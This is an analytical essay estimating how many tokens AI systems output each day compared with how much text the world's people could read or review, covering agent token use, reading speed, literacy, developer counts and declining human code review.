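Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. Its first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and source code. At every step the agent writes 400 tokens, mostly a command for a tool, and the tool returns 1,600. Each request is therefore 2,000 tokens longer than the one before, and the provider caches everything it has already received.

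| Step | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 36,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| All ten steps | 252,000 | 38,000 | 4,000 |

The agent wrote 4,000 of the 294,000 processed tokens, or 1.4 percent. Cached tokens make up 86 percent of the total. Excluding them leaves 42,000 tokens, of which the agent wrote 9.5 percent.

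Longer jobs have lower output shares. Output grows in proportion to the number of steps, but total input grows roughly with the square of that number, because each step adds a request that is longer than the last. Over 100 steps, the same agent would write 40,000 tokens and take in 11.9 million, an output share of 0.3 percent. Software that summarises or deletes old history would slow this decline.

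*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens that OpenHands, an open-source agent, used on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public software projects. The study used eight models and four runs per task. An average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and most of the difference was input. For the one model examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest category in every phase. Output was relatively high only at the start, when the agent made its plan. A history that lengthens at a steady rate makes input grow quadratically, as in the example. This is slower than the exponential growth that Bai and colleagues describe.

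Some of this input adds nothing to the result. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the expensive runs included more repeated views and edits of the same files. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. A company can therefore process many more tokens without finishing any more work.

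Even simple tasks can require a lot of input. Ding and colleagues gave nine models tasks such as finding the nearest pizza shop or summarising a news article, with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Together the models processed 197 million input tokens and generated 1.2 million, so output was 0.6 percent of the total. The models usually called one tool at a time, so the conversation history had to be sent again with each additional call.

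### Output shares in real traffic

In ordinary conversations, unlike in agent work, the messages contain more output than input. In five public collections of chats that Ding and colleagues compare, the average reply was 1.5 to 6.3 times as long as the average prompt, so output made up 60 to 86 percent of the text. These conversations had only one to three exchanges on average. A commercial chatbot also sends the model its own instructions, and often search results or uploaded documents, so its output share is lower than the share calculated from the messages alone.

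The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025 its models took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, so output was about 22 percent of the total. This is a rare case of a large provider publishing input and output separately, but the figures are old, and agents have become much more common since.

Ding and colleagues obtained more detailed data from OpenRouter, covering daily token totals for popular models from February to May 2025. The median model produced one output token for every nine input tokens, an output share of 10 percent. Across models, the share ranged from 2 to 42 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest share, and its average request contained almost 29,000 input tokens. The median gives each model equal weight regardless of how much it was used, so it does not show the output share of the platform as a whole.

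Aubakirova and colleagues followed the same platform until November 2025, using records of more than 100 trillion tokens but not the text itself. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, while the average output, including reasoning, grew from about 150 to 400. The output share therefore fell from about 9 percent to about 6. (They also give an average of just over 5,400 tokens for prompt and output together, which would make it 7 percent.)

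Programming was the main cause of the longer prompts. Requests about code routinely contained more than 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories hardly grew. Programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens also rose from about 11 percent in early 2025 to more than half late in the year, although that estimate relies on an automatic classifier and a sample of about 0.25 percent of requests.

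Newer figures from Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, show how much the output share depends on whether cached tokens are counted. In spring 2026, Cursor released a report on two years of usage. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Cursor's models took in about ten tokens for each one they wrote, an output share of 9 percent, not counting cached tokens. With cached tokens included, 90 percent of Cursor's tokens were cached input, 2.5 percent were input being stored in the cache, 7 percent were other input, and 0.6 percent were output.

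The main token count on a Cursor customer's dashboard is the larger total, which adds up all four categories, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Discrepancies between cursor-CLI `usage` and billing*.

Individual records from coding agents are consistent with Cursor's lower figure. Willison had OpenAI's Codex work on a game for 52 minutes in August 2026, and it wrote 148,000 of the 33.3 million tokens it used, or 0.4 percent. *Current Utilization*, one developer's public log of Claude use, shows 1.27 billion tokens, of which 0.3 percent were output. *State of AI coding spend*, which pools the usage of 800 developers, shows an output share of 0.2 percent. Those developers submitted their own figures and are unusually heavy users, with a median of 26 active days per submission period.

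| Sample | Output share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five public collections of chats, messages only | 60–86% | Ding and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, one day in early 2025 | 22% | DeepSeek |
| OpenRouter, median model, February to May 2025 | 10% | Ding and colleagues |
| OpenRouter, average request, late 2025 | 6% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Cursor, without cached tokens | 9% | Gergely |
| Cursor, with cached tokens | 0.6% | Gergely |
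| Nine models in tests with tools, 2025 | 0.6% | Ding and colleagues |
| One Codex session, August 2026 | 0.4% | Willison |
| One developer's log | 0.3% | *Current Utilization* |
| 800 developers | 0.2% | *State of AI coding spend* |

### How much traffic comes from agents?

The overall share depends on how much of the world's traffic resembles DeepSeek's in 2025 and how much resembles Cursor's. OpenRouter has tried to separate agents' token use from people's. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* (2026) gives figures that Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, shared in August 2026, with agents using 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion. People last used more tokens than agents on 6 February. Over the next six months, agents' use grew 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold.

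The article calls these weekly amounts, but they are almost certainly daily. They add up to 8.7 trillion tokens, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts OpenRouter's total traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or 8.2 trillion a day.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the comparison in its newsletter on 21 August. According to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026), the firm attributed more than 85 percent of agents' tokens to cached prompts. Walker put the share at about 70 percent, apparently using a different measure. By either figure, most of the 7.3 trillion tokens are earlier text sent to the model again.

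The split between agents and people is an estimate. OpenRouter uses seven behavioural signals to infer whether a request comes from an agent or a person, but it has not published their weights, so nobody outside the company can check the result. One program, Hermes Agent, accounted for about a fifth of the agents' tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and the company estimates that it handles only about 1 percent of the world's AI traffic.

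Agents may still write less new text than the models people use directly. If agents on OpenRouter have Cursor's output share of 0.6 percent, they write about 44 billion tokens a day. If people's requests have the platform's late-2025 average of 6 percent, they produce 84 billion, nearly twice as much from a fifth as many tokens. The whole platform's output share would then be about 1.5 percent. If people's requests had DeepSeek's share of 22 percent instead, the platform's would be 4 percent.

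### A working range

Given these figures, Thompson's assumption of 25 percent looks high. He acknowledges that agents and coding use proportionally more input. DeepSeek's share came close to 25 percent, but that was before agents overtook people on OpenRouter. Thompson's figure works better as an upper limit.

A reasonable estimate is that 5 to 25 percent of all the tokens AI processes are output, with 11 percent as a middle value. Eleven percent is the geometric mean of the two ends, so each is a little more than a factor of two away. The share would also be 11 percent if half of the world's processed tokens came from services with DeepSeek's output share and half from agents with Cursor's. It would be 5 percent if services like DeepSeek's supplied about a fifth of the tokens and agents like Cursor's supplied the rest.

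The middle value gives about 67 trillion output tokens a day for mid-2026, based on the floor of 605 trillion processed tokens a day. The ends of the range give 30 trillion and 151 trillion.

The true share is more likely to be below this range than above it. If the published totals include cached tokens and agents account for as much of the world's traffic as they do of OpenRouter's, the share could be 1.5 percent, and only 9 trillion of the 605 trillion tokens would be output. That figure should not be the main estimate, because ChatGPT, Doubao and Google's products serve hundreds of millions of people who are not developers, and OpenRouter's data are a poor guide to their use. Generated images and video may also add to output in the published totals. The 1.5 percent is still a useful low case, especially since the share appears to be falling as agents spread.

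### Reasoning and tool calls

Much of the output never appears on a screen. No company has published how much of its output users see, but there is some evidence of what the rest consists of.

Reasoning is probably the largest part of AI output in chat. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models designed to reason handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, up from almost none at the start of the year. That figure includes everything users sent to those models and every answer they were shown, so the share of reasoning tokens was smaller.

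The growth in average output gives a rough estimate of how much of it is reasoning. Output per request rose from 150 tokens to 400, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning. If reasoning accounts for between half and all of the increase, it made up 31 to 63 percent of the 400 tokens. This assumes that earlier outputs contained no reasoning and that visible answers did not get shorter.

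Two DeepSeek models allow a more direct comparison, because R1 reasons before it answers and the tested version of V3 does not. In OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025, prompts to both models averaged about 7,600 tokens. V3 wrote 322 tokens per request and R1 wrote 771. When Ding and colleagues gave both models the same tasks with tools, V3 wrote 177 tokens per request and R1 wrote 700. If the extra tokens were all reasoning, then reasoning made up 58 percent of R1's output in ordinary traffic and 75 percent in the tests.

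Thompson's figure is much higher. He says reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query as non-reasoning models, but gives no source. That would make reasoning 90 percent or more of their output. Hard problems can need that much, but R1's averages were only 2.4 and 4 times V3's. Newer models may reason at greater length.

R1, unlike OpenAI's models, can show users its full reasoning, so whether people see reasoning tokens may depend on the service.

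Agents also write a lot of text for other programs, including tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and tells it what to do, such as open a file or search the web. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports figures from Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, for one family of leading models. About 55 percent of requests offered the model a tool, and 46 percent of all outputs ended in a tool call.

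Clark's percentages count requests, not tokens, so they don't show how much of the text was tool calls. In the ten-step example, nine of the ten outputs go to tools and the last goes to the user. The user therefore sees a tenth of what the agent wrote, or about a twentieth if half of the final output is reasoning.

Some tool calls contain text that a person would want to check. For example, a coding agent usually writes code by calling a tool that edits a file. The code may never appear in the chat, but the programmer can open the file or look at a list of changes. If nobody does, a count of visible tokens would leave the code out, even though it may be the only lasting product of the job.

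Programmers increasingly do not look at the code that agents write. According to Gergely, the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code (record it as a finished change) without a manual step rose from 10 percent to around 40 percent in one month. This happened around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In February 2026, Willison described a team at the software company StrongDM that works without anyone looking at the code its agents produce.

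### Who receives the output

Output is also concentrated among a small share of users. Cursor's *Insights Lab* attributes nearly two-thirds of all tokens to the top 10 percent of users. Gergely reports that the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines of code a week, while the top 1 percent generate 30,000 to 40,000.

Growth also differs between companies. According to OpenAI data cited by PPC Land, the typical business has roughly doubled its output tokens, while the top tenth have increased theirs more than 17-fold since April 2025. Most of the new text therefore goes to organisations that already had the most to read.

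In the most extreme case, according to Thompson, one OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day. If only 0.2 percent of those were output, that would still be 40 million tokens of new text each day. At 238 words a minute, one day's output would take about 2,100 hours to read.

A rough estimate of visible output can start from the earlier assumption that on OpenRouter people's requests produce 84 billion tokens a day and agents write 44 billion. If people see half of the first amount and a twentieth of the second, about a third of all output is visible, or one in every 200 processed tokens. If reasoning makes up two-thirds of the output instead of half, the visible share falls to about a quarter. Traffic with more chat would have a higher visible share. In the half-and-half mixture that gives an output share of 11 percent, chat produces nearly all of the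 output, and about half of it would be visible. A range of a quarter to a half is therefore plausible, but the visible share for agents comes from an invented example, and the one for chat mostly from models more than a year old.

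## How much could the world's population read?

If every literate adult read AI output for an hour a day, together they would read about 105 trillion tokens daily. This total is the reading capacity used to calculate the readable fraction. Researchers have measured reading speed well for university students, but the number of readers and their reading time depend heavily on how each is defined.

### How fast do people read?

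*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies of silent reading from 1901 to 2019, with 18,573 participants. The average speed was 238 words a minute. Most adults read English non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute.

The figure of 238 words a minute is an average over all the studies, including some that used fiction or other European languages. Brysbaert treats it as the speed for English non-fiction because he assumes most of the texts were of that kind. His figure for fiction, 260 words a minute, comes from 48 people who timed themselves reading the next book on their list. All of them were current or former university students, and 14 had a PhD.

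Psychologists had often given 300 words a minute as the normal reading speed. One influential source for that number was the psychologist Rayner's table of ten skilled readers, and Brysbaert found that the ten were probably undergraduates at MIT. Other experiments that Rayner worked on at the time had more participants and found speeds of 190 to 265 words a minute.

Brysbaert's participants were not typical of the world's readers either. Most were university students reading their first language, and he left out people over 60, who tend to read more slowly. When Henry, Van Dyke and Kuperman (2018) tested students and people from outside the university on short texts, the students averaged 248 words a minute and the others 218.

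Speed also depends on the text. Long words take longer to read, so Brysbaert adjusts the average for word length:

expected speed = 238 × 4.6 / average number of letters per word

English non-fiction averages 4.6 letters per word. Brysbaert's article averages 5.1, which gives an expected reading speed of 215 words a minute. For two easy passages from a 1978 experiment, the formula predicts 261 words a minute, and the participants read at 262. For the difficult passages it predicts 203, but the participants read at 182, so the formula can overestimate the speed for hard material.

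People often read more slowly when nobody is watching them. Daniel and Woody (2013) gave students a chapter of a psychology textbook. Those in the laboratory finished in 34 minutes, while those at home took 69 minutes and did no better on a quiz. Interruptions and daydreaming probably took up some of the extra time. In another experiment that Brysbaert reviews, participants were thinking about something else during 36 to 42 percent of the sentences they read.

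Records from e-readers are mixed. About 8,000 users of a Russian e-book app averaged 150 words a minute, equivalent to about 187 in English, because Russian needs fewer words for the same content. But an e-reader company reported that its average customer finished *Mockingjay*, a popular novel of 101,000 words, in seven hours, or about 240 words a minute. For billions of people reading ordinary text every day, 238 words a minute is more likely too high than too low.

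### Could people read faster?

The eyes limit how fast a person can read. They stop briefly, take in a few letters and jump to the next place. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by Seidenberg (2017), which assumes four stops a second and seven letters at each stop. That comes to 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words at six characters per word, including the space.

People can read faster for short periods. Rubin and Turano (1992) gave participants less and less time to read paragraphs of about 100 words, as long as they could still answer three of four questions. The median speed was 790 words a minute. When the words appeared one after another in the same place, so their eyes did not have to move, six of the nine participants reached 1,652 words a minute, the highest speed the test allowed.

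Nobody has shown that people can sustain this. Benedetto and colleagues (2015) had participants read a chapter of an Orwell novel one word at a time for more than 20 minutes, with a button to pause the text. They averaged 200 words a minute, no faster than normal reading, and understood less than people who read the chapter in a book. Listening to AI output at high speed would not help much either. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several experiments found that people understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, only slightly faster than reading.

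Skimming is faster because the reader skips text. Carver (1992) put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for a particular word at 650. Brysbaert thinks skimmers may scan or skip large parts of a text and read the rest normally. If so, they find mistakes only in the parts they read.

Counting skipped words as read would make reading capacity almost meaningless. A daily newspaper in the Netherlands has about 40,000 words, so if skipped words count, someone who finishes it in an hour reads 667 words a minute. Brysbaert points out that a researcher who reads only the 196-word abstract of his article, which has 35,000 words including references, would be reading 42,000 words a minute.

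Reading to remember a text is much slower than ordinary reading. Dirix and colleagues (2019) found that students read at 189 words a minute but studied similar texts at 54. Based on the experiments he reviews, Brysbaert suggests a rate of about 100 words a minute when people have to recall what they read. At that rate, people read about 8,000 tokens an hour instead of 19,000.

### Other languages

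Average reading speeds in words per minute differ widely between languages, partly because the same content takes more words in some languages than in others. Brysbaert gives 278 for Spanish, 195 for Finnish and 181 for Arabic. Using Google Translate, he estimates that a 1,000-word English text becomes about 764 words in Finnish and 822 in Arabic. Converted to English words, the average speeds are 255 words a minute for Finnish and 220 for Arabic.

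Liversedge and colleagues (2016) tested this more directly, using closely matched versions of eight short texts in English, Finnish and Chinese. Reading time per sentence did not differ significantly between the languages.

The gap between the fastest and slowest of the 12 languages in Brysbaert's table is as wide after the adjustment as before. The adjustment raises Korean from 226 words a minute to 327 and lowers French from 214 to 202. Many of these averages come from only three to seven studies, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. The 12 adjusted speeds average about 257 words a minute, close enough to the English figure of 238 to use that figure for everyone.

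The same page often takes more tokens in other languages than in English. This raises both reading capacity and AI output as measured in tokens, so the effect largely cancels out if the AI total has the same mix of languages.

People read more slowly in a second language. Cop, Drieghe and Duyck (2015) had Dutch speakers with reasonably good English read half a novel in each language, and they were 17 percent slower in English. The difference can be much larger. Hirai (1999) tested Japanese university students who had studied English for at least six years. Those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly read English at 139 words a minute, and the rest at 61. If the world's AI text were shared out among readers who do not know its language well, they could therefore cover less of it.

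### How many people can read?

Worldwide, 88 percent of people aged 15 and over were literate in 2024, up from 86 percent in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The rate is above 95 percent in Europe, the Americas and eastern Asia, but only 69 percent in sub-Saharan Africa.

The website *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives a UN projection of 8.3 billion people for July 2026. About 2 billion of them are under 15, according to the UN data in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*. The number of literate adults is therefore:

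(8.3 billion − 2.0 billion) × 0.88 ≈ 5.5 billion

UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts the number of adults who could not read in 2024 at 739 million, while the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education* gives 754 million. Subtracting either number from 6.3 billion also leaves about 5.5 billion.

But "literate" is a low standard. It means being able to read and write a simple sentence about one's daily life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) warns that the figures do not show whether people can fill out a job application or read health instructions. The UN report estimates that only 58 percent of pupils worldwide had reached a minimum reading level by the end of primary school in 2019.

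Many of the 5.5 billion probably read far more slowly than a university student. No one has measured their speed worldwide, but American schoolchildren give some idea of how fast inexperienced readers read. Taylor (1965) found that they averaged 80 words a minute in first grade, 158 in fourth grade and 250 in twelfth grade. If the world's literate adults averaged 150 words a minute, their reading capacity would be 37 percent lower than at 238.

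Leaving out children affects the estimate less. About 690 million people are between 10 and 14. If they all read at the speeds Taylor found for those ages, they would add about a tenth to adults' reading capacity.

### From one reader to the world

An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens:

238 words per minute × 60 minutes × 1.33 tokens per word ≈ 19,000 tokens

Eight hours, a full working day with no breaks, come to 152,000 tokens. If all 5.5 billion literate adults read for one hour, the total is:

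5.5 billion × 19,000 tokens ≈ 105 trillion tokens a day

Reading for all 16 waking hours would give 16 times as much, or about 1,670 trillion tokens. People could never reach this upper limit, because they would have no time to work, cook or talk to anyone. Sixteen waking hours may also be too many, since Americans slept for an average of 9.03 hours a day in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey. Fifteen waking hours would give about 1,570 trillion tokens.

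The one-hour total is also a rough estimate, because it depends on the assumed reading speed and number of tokens per word. At 150 words a minute, it would be 66 trillion tokens instead of 105 trillion. At 238 words a minute, with a newer tokenizer that produces 1.8 tokens per word, it would be 141 trillion.

### How long do people actually read?

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 16 minutes a day reading for personal interest in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). They watched television for 2.6 hours a day. People over 65 read for 32 minutes and those between 15 and 24 for about 10.

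Most people do not read for pleasure on a given day. An analysis of more than 236,000 time diaries, reported by Beyond Borders News, found that the share who did fell from about 28 percent in 2004 to 16 percent in 2023. The 2023 average, counting people who did not read, was about 16 minutes, so those who did read spent a little over an hour and a half on it. A small group of people therefore does most of the measured reading.

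If all 5.5 billion literate adults read for 16 minutes a day, they would read about 28 trillion tokens a day. But the 16 minutes is an American figure that leaves out a lot of reading. It covers books, magazines, newspapers, e-books and even audiobooks, but not reading for work or school. The survey also records only a person's main activity at a time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in personal care activities averaged 9.8 hours per day* (2026). Someone who reads messages while watching television is therefore counted as watching television, and someone who follows a recipe is probably counted as cooking. Short bits of reading are also easy to forget when people recall their day.

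Reading on screens is hard to separate from other screen use. Americans spent another 13 minutes a day using a computer for leisure, not counting games. If all of that were reading, the total would rise to 29 minutes a day, or 51 trillion tokens for the world.

People probably read more at work than for leisure. Employed Americans worked an average of 5.02 hours a day in 2025, including days off. If they spent a quarter of that time reading emails, documents and other text, they would read for about 75 minutes a day at work, nearly five times the average for leisure reading. The quarter is an assumption, and the actual share must vary widely between jobs, for example between lawyers and bus drivers.

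China's 23rd National Reading Survey gives another upper estimate. According to GMT8 Press' *Last year, the average person spent nearly 110 minutes on their phone* (2026), 79 percent of Chinese adults read on mobile devices in 2025, and the average person spent nearly 110 minutes a day on their phone. That time includes all phone use, not just reading, so it isn't comparable with the American 16 minutes. If everyone in the world read for 110 minutes a day, they would read about 192 trillion tokens daily.

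| Reading time per person per day | Tokens per person | 5.5 billion people, trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (American leisure reading) | 5,100 | 28 |
| 29 minutes (leisure reading and computer use) | 9,300 | 51 |
| 1 hour | 19,000 | 105 |
| 110 minutes (Chinese phone use) | 35,000 | 192 |
| 8 hours | 152,000 | 836 |
| 16 hours | 304,000 | 1,670 |

The first, second and fourth rows apply one country's reading habits to the whole world, which is a large assumption. Americans and Chinese people are more likely to be literate than people in many other countries, and they may have more to read.

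People also already spend most of their measured reading time on text by human writers. The exact share is unknown because the diaries don't record who wrote the text. But the 16 minutes consist mainly of reading books, magazines and newspapers, and most books that people read were probably written without AI. The diaries are more likely to count asking a chatbot a question as computer use, or as part of the task the person needed the answer for. If AI text made up a tenth of the 16 minutes, people worldwide could read only 2.8 trillion tokens of it a day.

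People would therefore have to free up an hour for AI text to reach the 105 trillion figure. Americans could do that by watching about 40 percent less television.

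## How many people could review AI output, and how fast?

Most of the 5.5 billion adults who can read could not tell whether a computer program or a mathematical proof is correct. A reviewer needs the skill to find errors and the working time to look for them. Far fewer people can therefore review AI output than can read it, and who can review it depends on the kind of output. For example, a translator who can check a contract in Finnish probably can't check software.

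### How many software developers are there?

Programming is one of the main uses of AI models, and developers already check each other's code as part of their jobs. Estimates of the number of developers range from about 21 million to 225 million.

The largest counts of developers come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports more than 180 million developers, and @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) gives GitHub's total a year later as more than 225 million. These are probably counts of accounts, many of which belong to students, hobbyists or people who no longer program. GitHub's total includes 38.3 million in the United States alone, while SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) puts all of North America at about 9.5 million.

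SlashData, a market research firm, estimates the number of developers from account numbers, employment statistics and its own surveys. It estimated that there were 47.2 million, of whom 36.5 million were professionals. Its *Global Developer Population* (2025) raised the total to 48.4 million later that year. The firm counts "anyone involved in software development projects in any capacity", which includes people who build applications with visual tools and may never read code.

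JetBrains' *Data Playground* gives only 20.8 million professional developers for 2025. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, starts from national labour statistics and leaves out students and hobbyists, but includes some related jobs, such as statisticians and database administrators. Where a country has no data, it assumes a density of developers near the bottom of the region's range, which keeps the total low. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. According to JetBrains (2025), the method it used in 2023 gave about 13.4 million professionals for that year, while its current series gives 18.2 million.

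Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives a figure in between, 27 million developers. The company's *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025) describes a method that combines secondary research with a proprietary model, so outsiders cannot check it.

| What the count covers | Millions of people | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on GitHub | 225 | September 2026 | @IT |
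| Professional and amateur developers | 48.4 | Q3 2025 | SlashData |
| Professional developers | 36.5 | Early 2025 | SlashData |
| Developers | 27 | Undated | Evans Data |
| Professional developers | 20.8 | 2025 | JetBrains |

The two counts of professionals were close in 2019. SlashData's *Global Developer Population 2019 Community Edition* (2019) gave 13 million, and JetBrains gives 14.1 million for the same year. Since then, SlashData's number has grown by about 19 percent a year and JetBrains' by about 7 percent. SlashData's broad definition may explain part of the difference, because it includes more people as visual tools spread.

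A round figure of 30 million professional developers lies between the two counts. This is a high estimate of the number of possible reviewers, since many developers know only a few programming languages and have never seen most of the systems that AI models now help write.

### Other reviewers

Editors, translators, content moderators and data annotators (people who label or rate examples used to train AI) can judge material that developers have no special skill in. Their worldwide numbers are much less certain, partly because many work part-time or under another job title. Ten million of them would add a third to a workforce of 30 million.

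The number of papers submitted for scientific peer review is easier to find than the number of reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites company reports that Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025 and Springer Nature 3.1 million. Editors reject many papers without review, but if half of all these submissions went to three reviewers each, the two publishers would need about 11 million reviews a year. At an assumed five hours per review, that is 55 million hours of work. If 30 million people shared it, they could finish in one day by working just under two hours each, but very few of them would know enough to review any given paper.

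The staff at AI companies and public institutes who examine how models behave are probably the smallest group. If there were 10,000 of them and each read AI output for two hours a day at ordinary reading speed, they would cover about 380 million tokens a day. The OpenAI employee who used 20 billion tokens a day may have generated 40 million of them, so ten such users might produce more text than the whole group could read.

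### How fast can people find mistakes?

In an often-quoted study of code review, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing program over ten months. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Their review software, from Smart Bear, recorded how long each review took and how many defects the reviewers found. Smart Bear summarised the results in an article on CM Crossroads.

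Smart Bear found that reviewers caught far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and fewer when they went faster. The article recommends reviewing no more than 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

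Other accounts of the study give similar limits. According to a passage quoted by Conley, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less, but noted that speeds varied enormously.

The study does not prove that speed caused the reviewers to miss defects. Reviewers may go quickly through simple code because it has few defects to find. Smart Bear also had a product to sell, and its article omits statistical details that are in a book. Still, the results would make sense if people find defects at a fairly steady rate, since going faster would spread the same number of discoveries over more code. Reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, which is 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour and would be 25 per thousand at 600.

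Cisco's developers often exceeded the recommended limits. The average review covered 1,280 lines. Reviews within the 400-line limit could account for at most 400 of every 1,280 lines, so at least two-thirds of the code was in reviews that were too large.

If a line of code has about 10 tokens, reviewing 400 lines an hour means reading 4,000 tokens an hour. That is about a fifth of the 19,000 tokens a person reads in an hour of ordinary prose, and close to the roughly 4,300 an hour that students read when they study a text they have to remember.

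Speeds for other kinds of review depend on how thorough the reviewer is. The table uses assumed speeds of 2,500 words an hour for a proofreader and 1,000 for a translator revising a text by comparing each sentence with the original. For peer review, it uses the same five hours per review as above and a length of 8,820 words, the average for the manuscripts examined in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

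| Activity | Tokens an hour | Share of ordinary reading speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 19,000 | 100% | Measured |
| Code inspection | 4,000 | 21% | Measured in lines; 10 tokens per line assumed |
| Proofreading | 3,300 | 18% | Assumed |
| Peer review | 2,300 | 12% | Length measured, time assumed |
| Revising a translation | 1,300 | 7% | Assumed |

A scientist who reviews a paper may also have to check its data, code and supplementary files. The papers in Kim and colleagues' sample had a median of 18 code files, so a full check may be slower than 12 percent of reading speed.

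### What happens to review when output doubles?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers at a mid-sized software company responded to a sudden increase in code. The study followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before merging it into the main version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

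The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Each developer's output began to rise when they started using AI and kept rising over months of use. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

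The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If the number of pull requests per developer doubled, the number of active developers also grew about 1.5-fold. The number of reviewers therefore seems to have grown because the company had more developers, not because a larger share of them reviewed.

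Human review became less common and less detailed. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while approvals without any comment stayed at about half. Reviews by AI programs rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The amount of human review rose even though these percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 a year later. If the review rates apply to the same periods, the number with any human review rose from 89 to 211, and the number with human comments from 39 to 65. The number that no human reviewed grew faster, from 11 to 99.

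Less review did not visibly lead to more broken code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. An approval without a comment may also mean the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. However, He and colleagues could not measure security flaws, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. These problems could take longer to appear than the study lasted.

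The company was also unusually well suited to AI coding tools. It paid for them without limiting their use, and it had many new projects, where the tools helped developers most. He et al. therefore treat the company's productivity gain as an upper limit for the industry. Companies with smaller gains may have less trouble reviewing the additional code.

Public software projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as before coding agents existed. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the difference, which suggests that a few very active contributors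 caused it.

The review rate for code from "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, so AI cannot explain the whole difference between these contributors and everyone else. The study could detect AI use only when it left a trace, so some of the code it classified as human was probably written with AI.

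### Can the workforce grow?

The number of developers is growing far more slowly than the amount of code. JetBrains puts the growth in developers at 6 percent in 2025. SlashData puts it at 10 percent in the year to early 2025 and expects it to slow further. Merged pull requests on GitHub rose fourfold in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026).

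Still, developers may have enough time to inspect much of this code. @IT reports that AI agents started about 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company changed 61 lines. If each of the 110 million were that long, inspecting them at 400 lines an hour would take about 17 million hours, or 34 minutes a month for each of 30 million developers. The average pull request is likely to be much longer than the median, because a few are huge. If they averaged 1,280 lines, as at Cisco, each developer would need nearly 12 hours a month.

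That is less than two working days of work. Matching the code to people who understand it is harder. A developer who has never seen a company's payment system cannot review a change to it in the few minutes that 61 lines would normally take, and the company may not let outsiders see the code.

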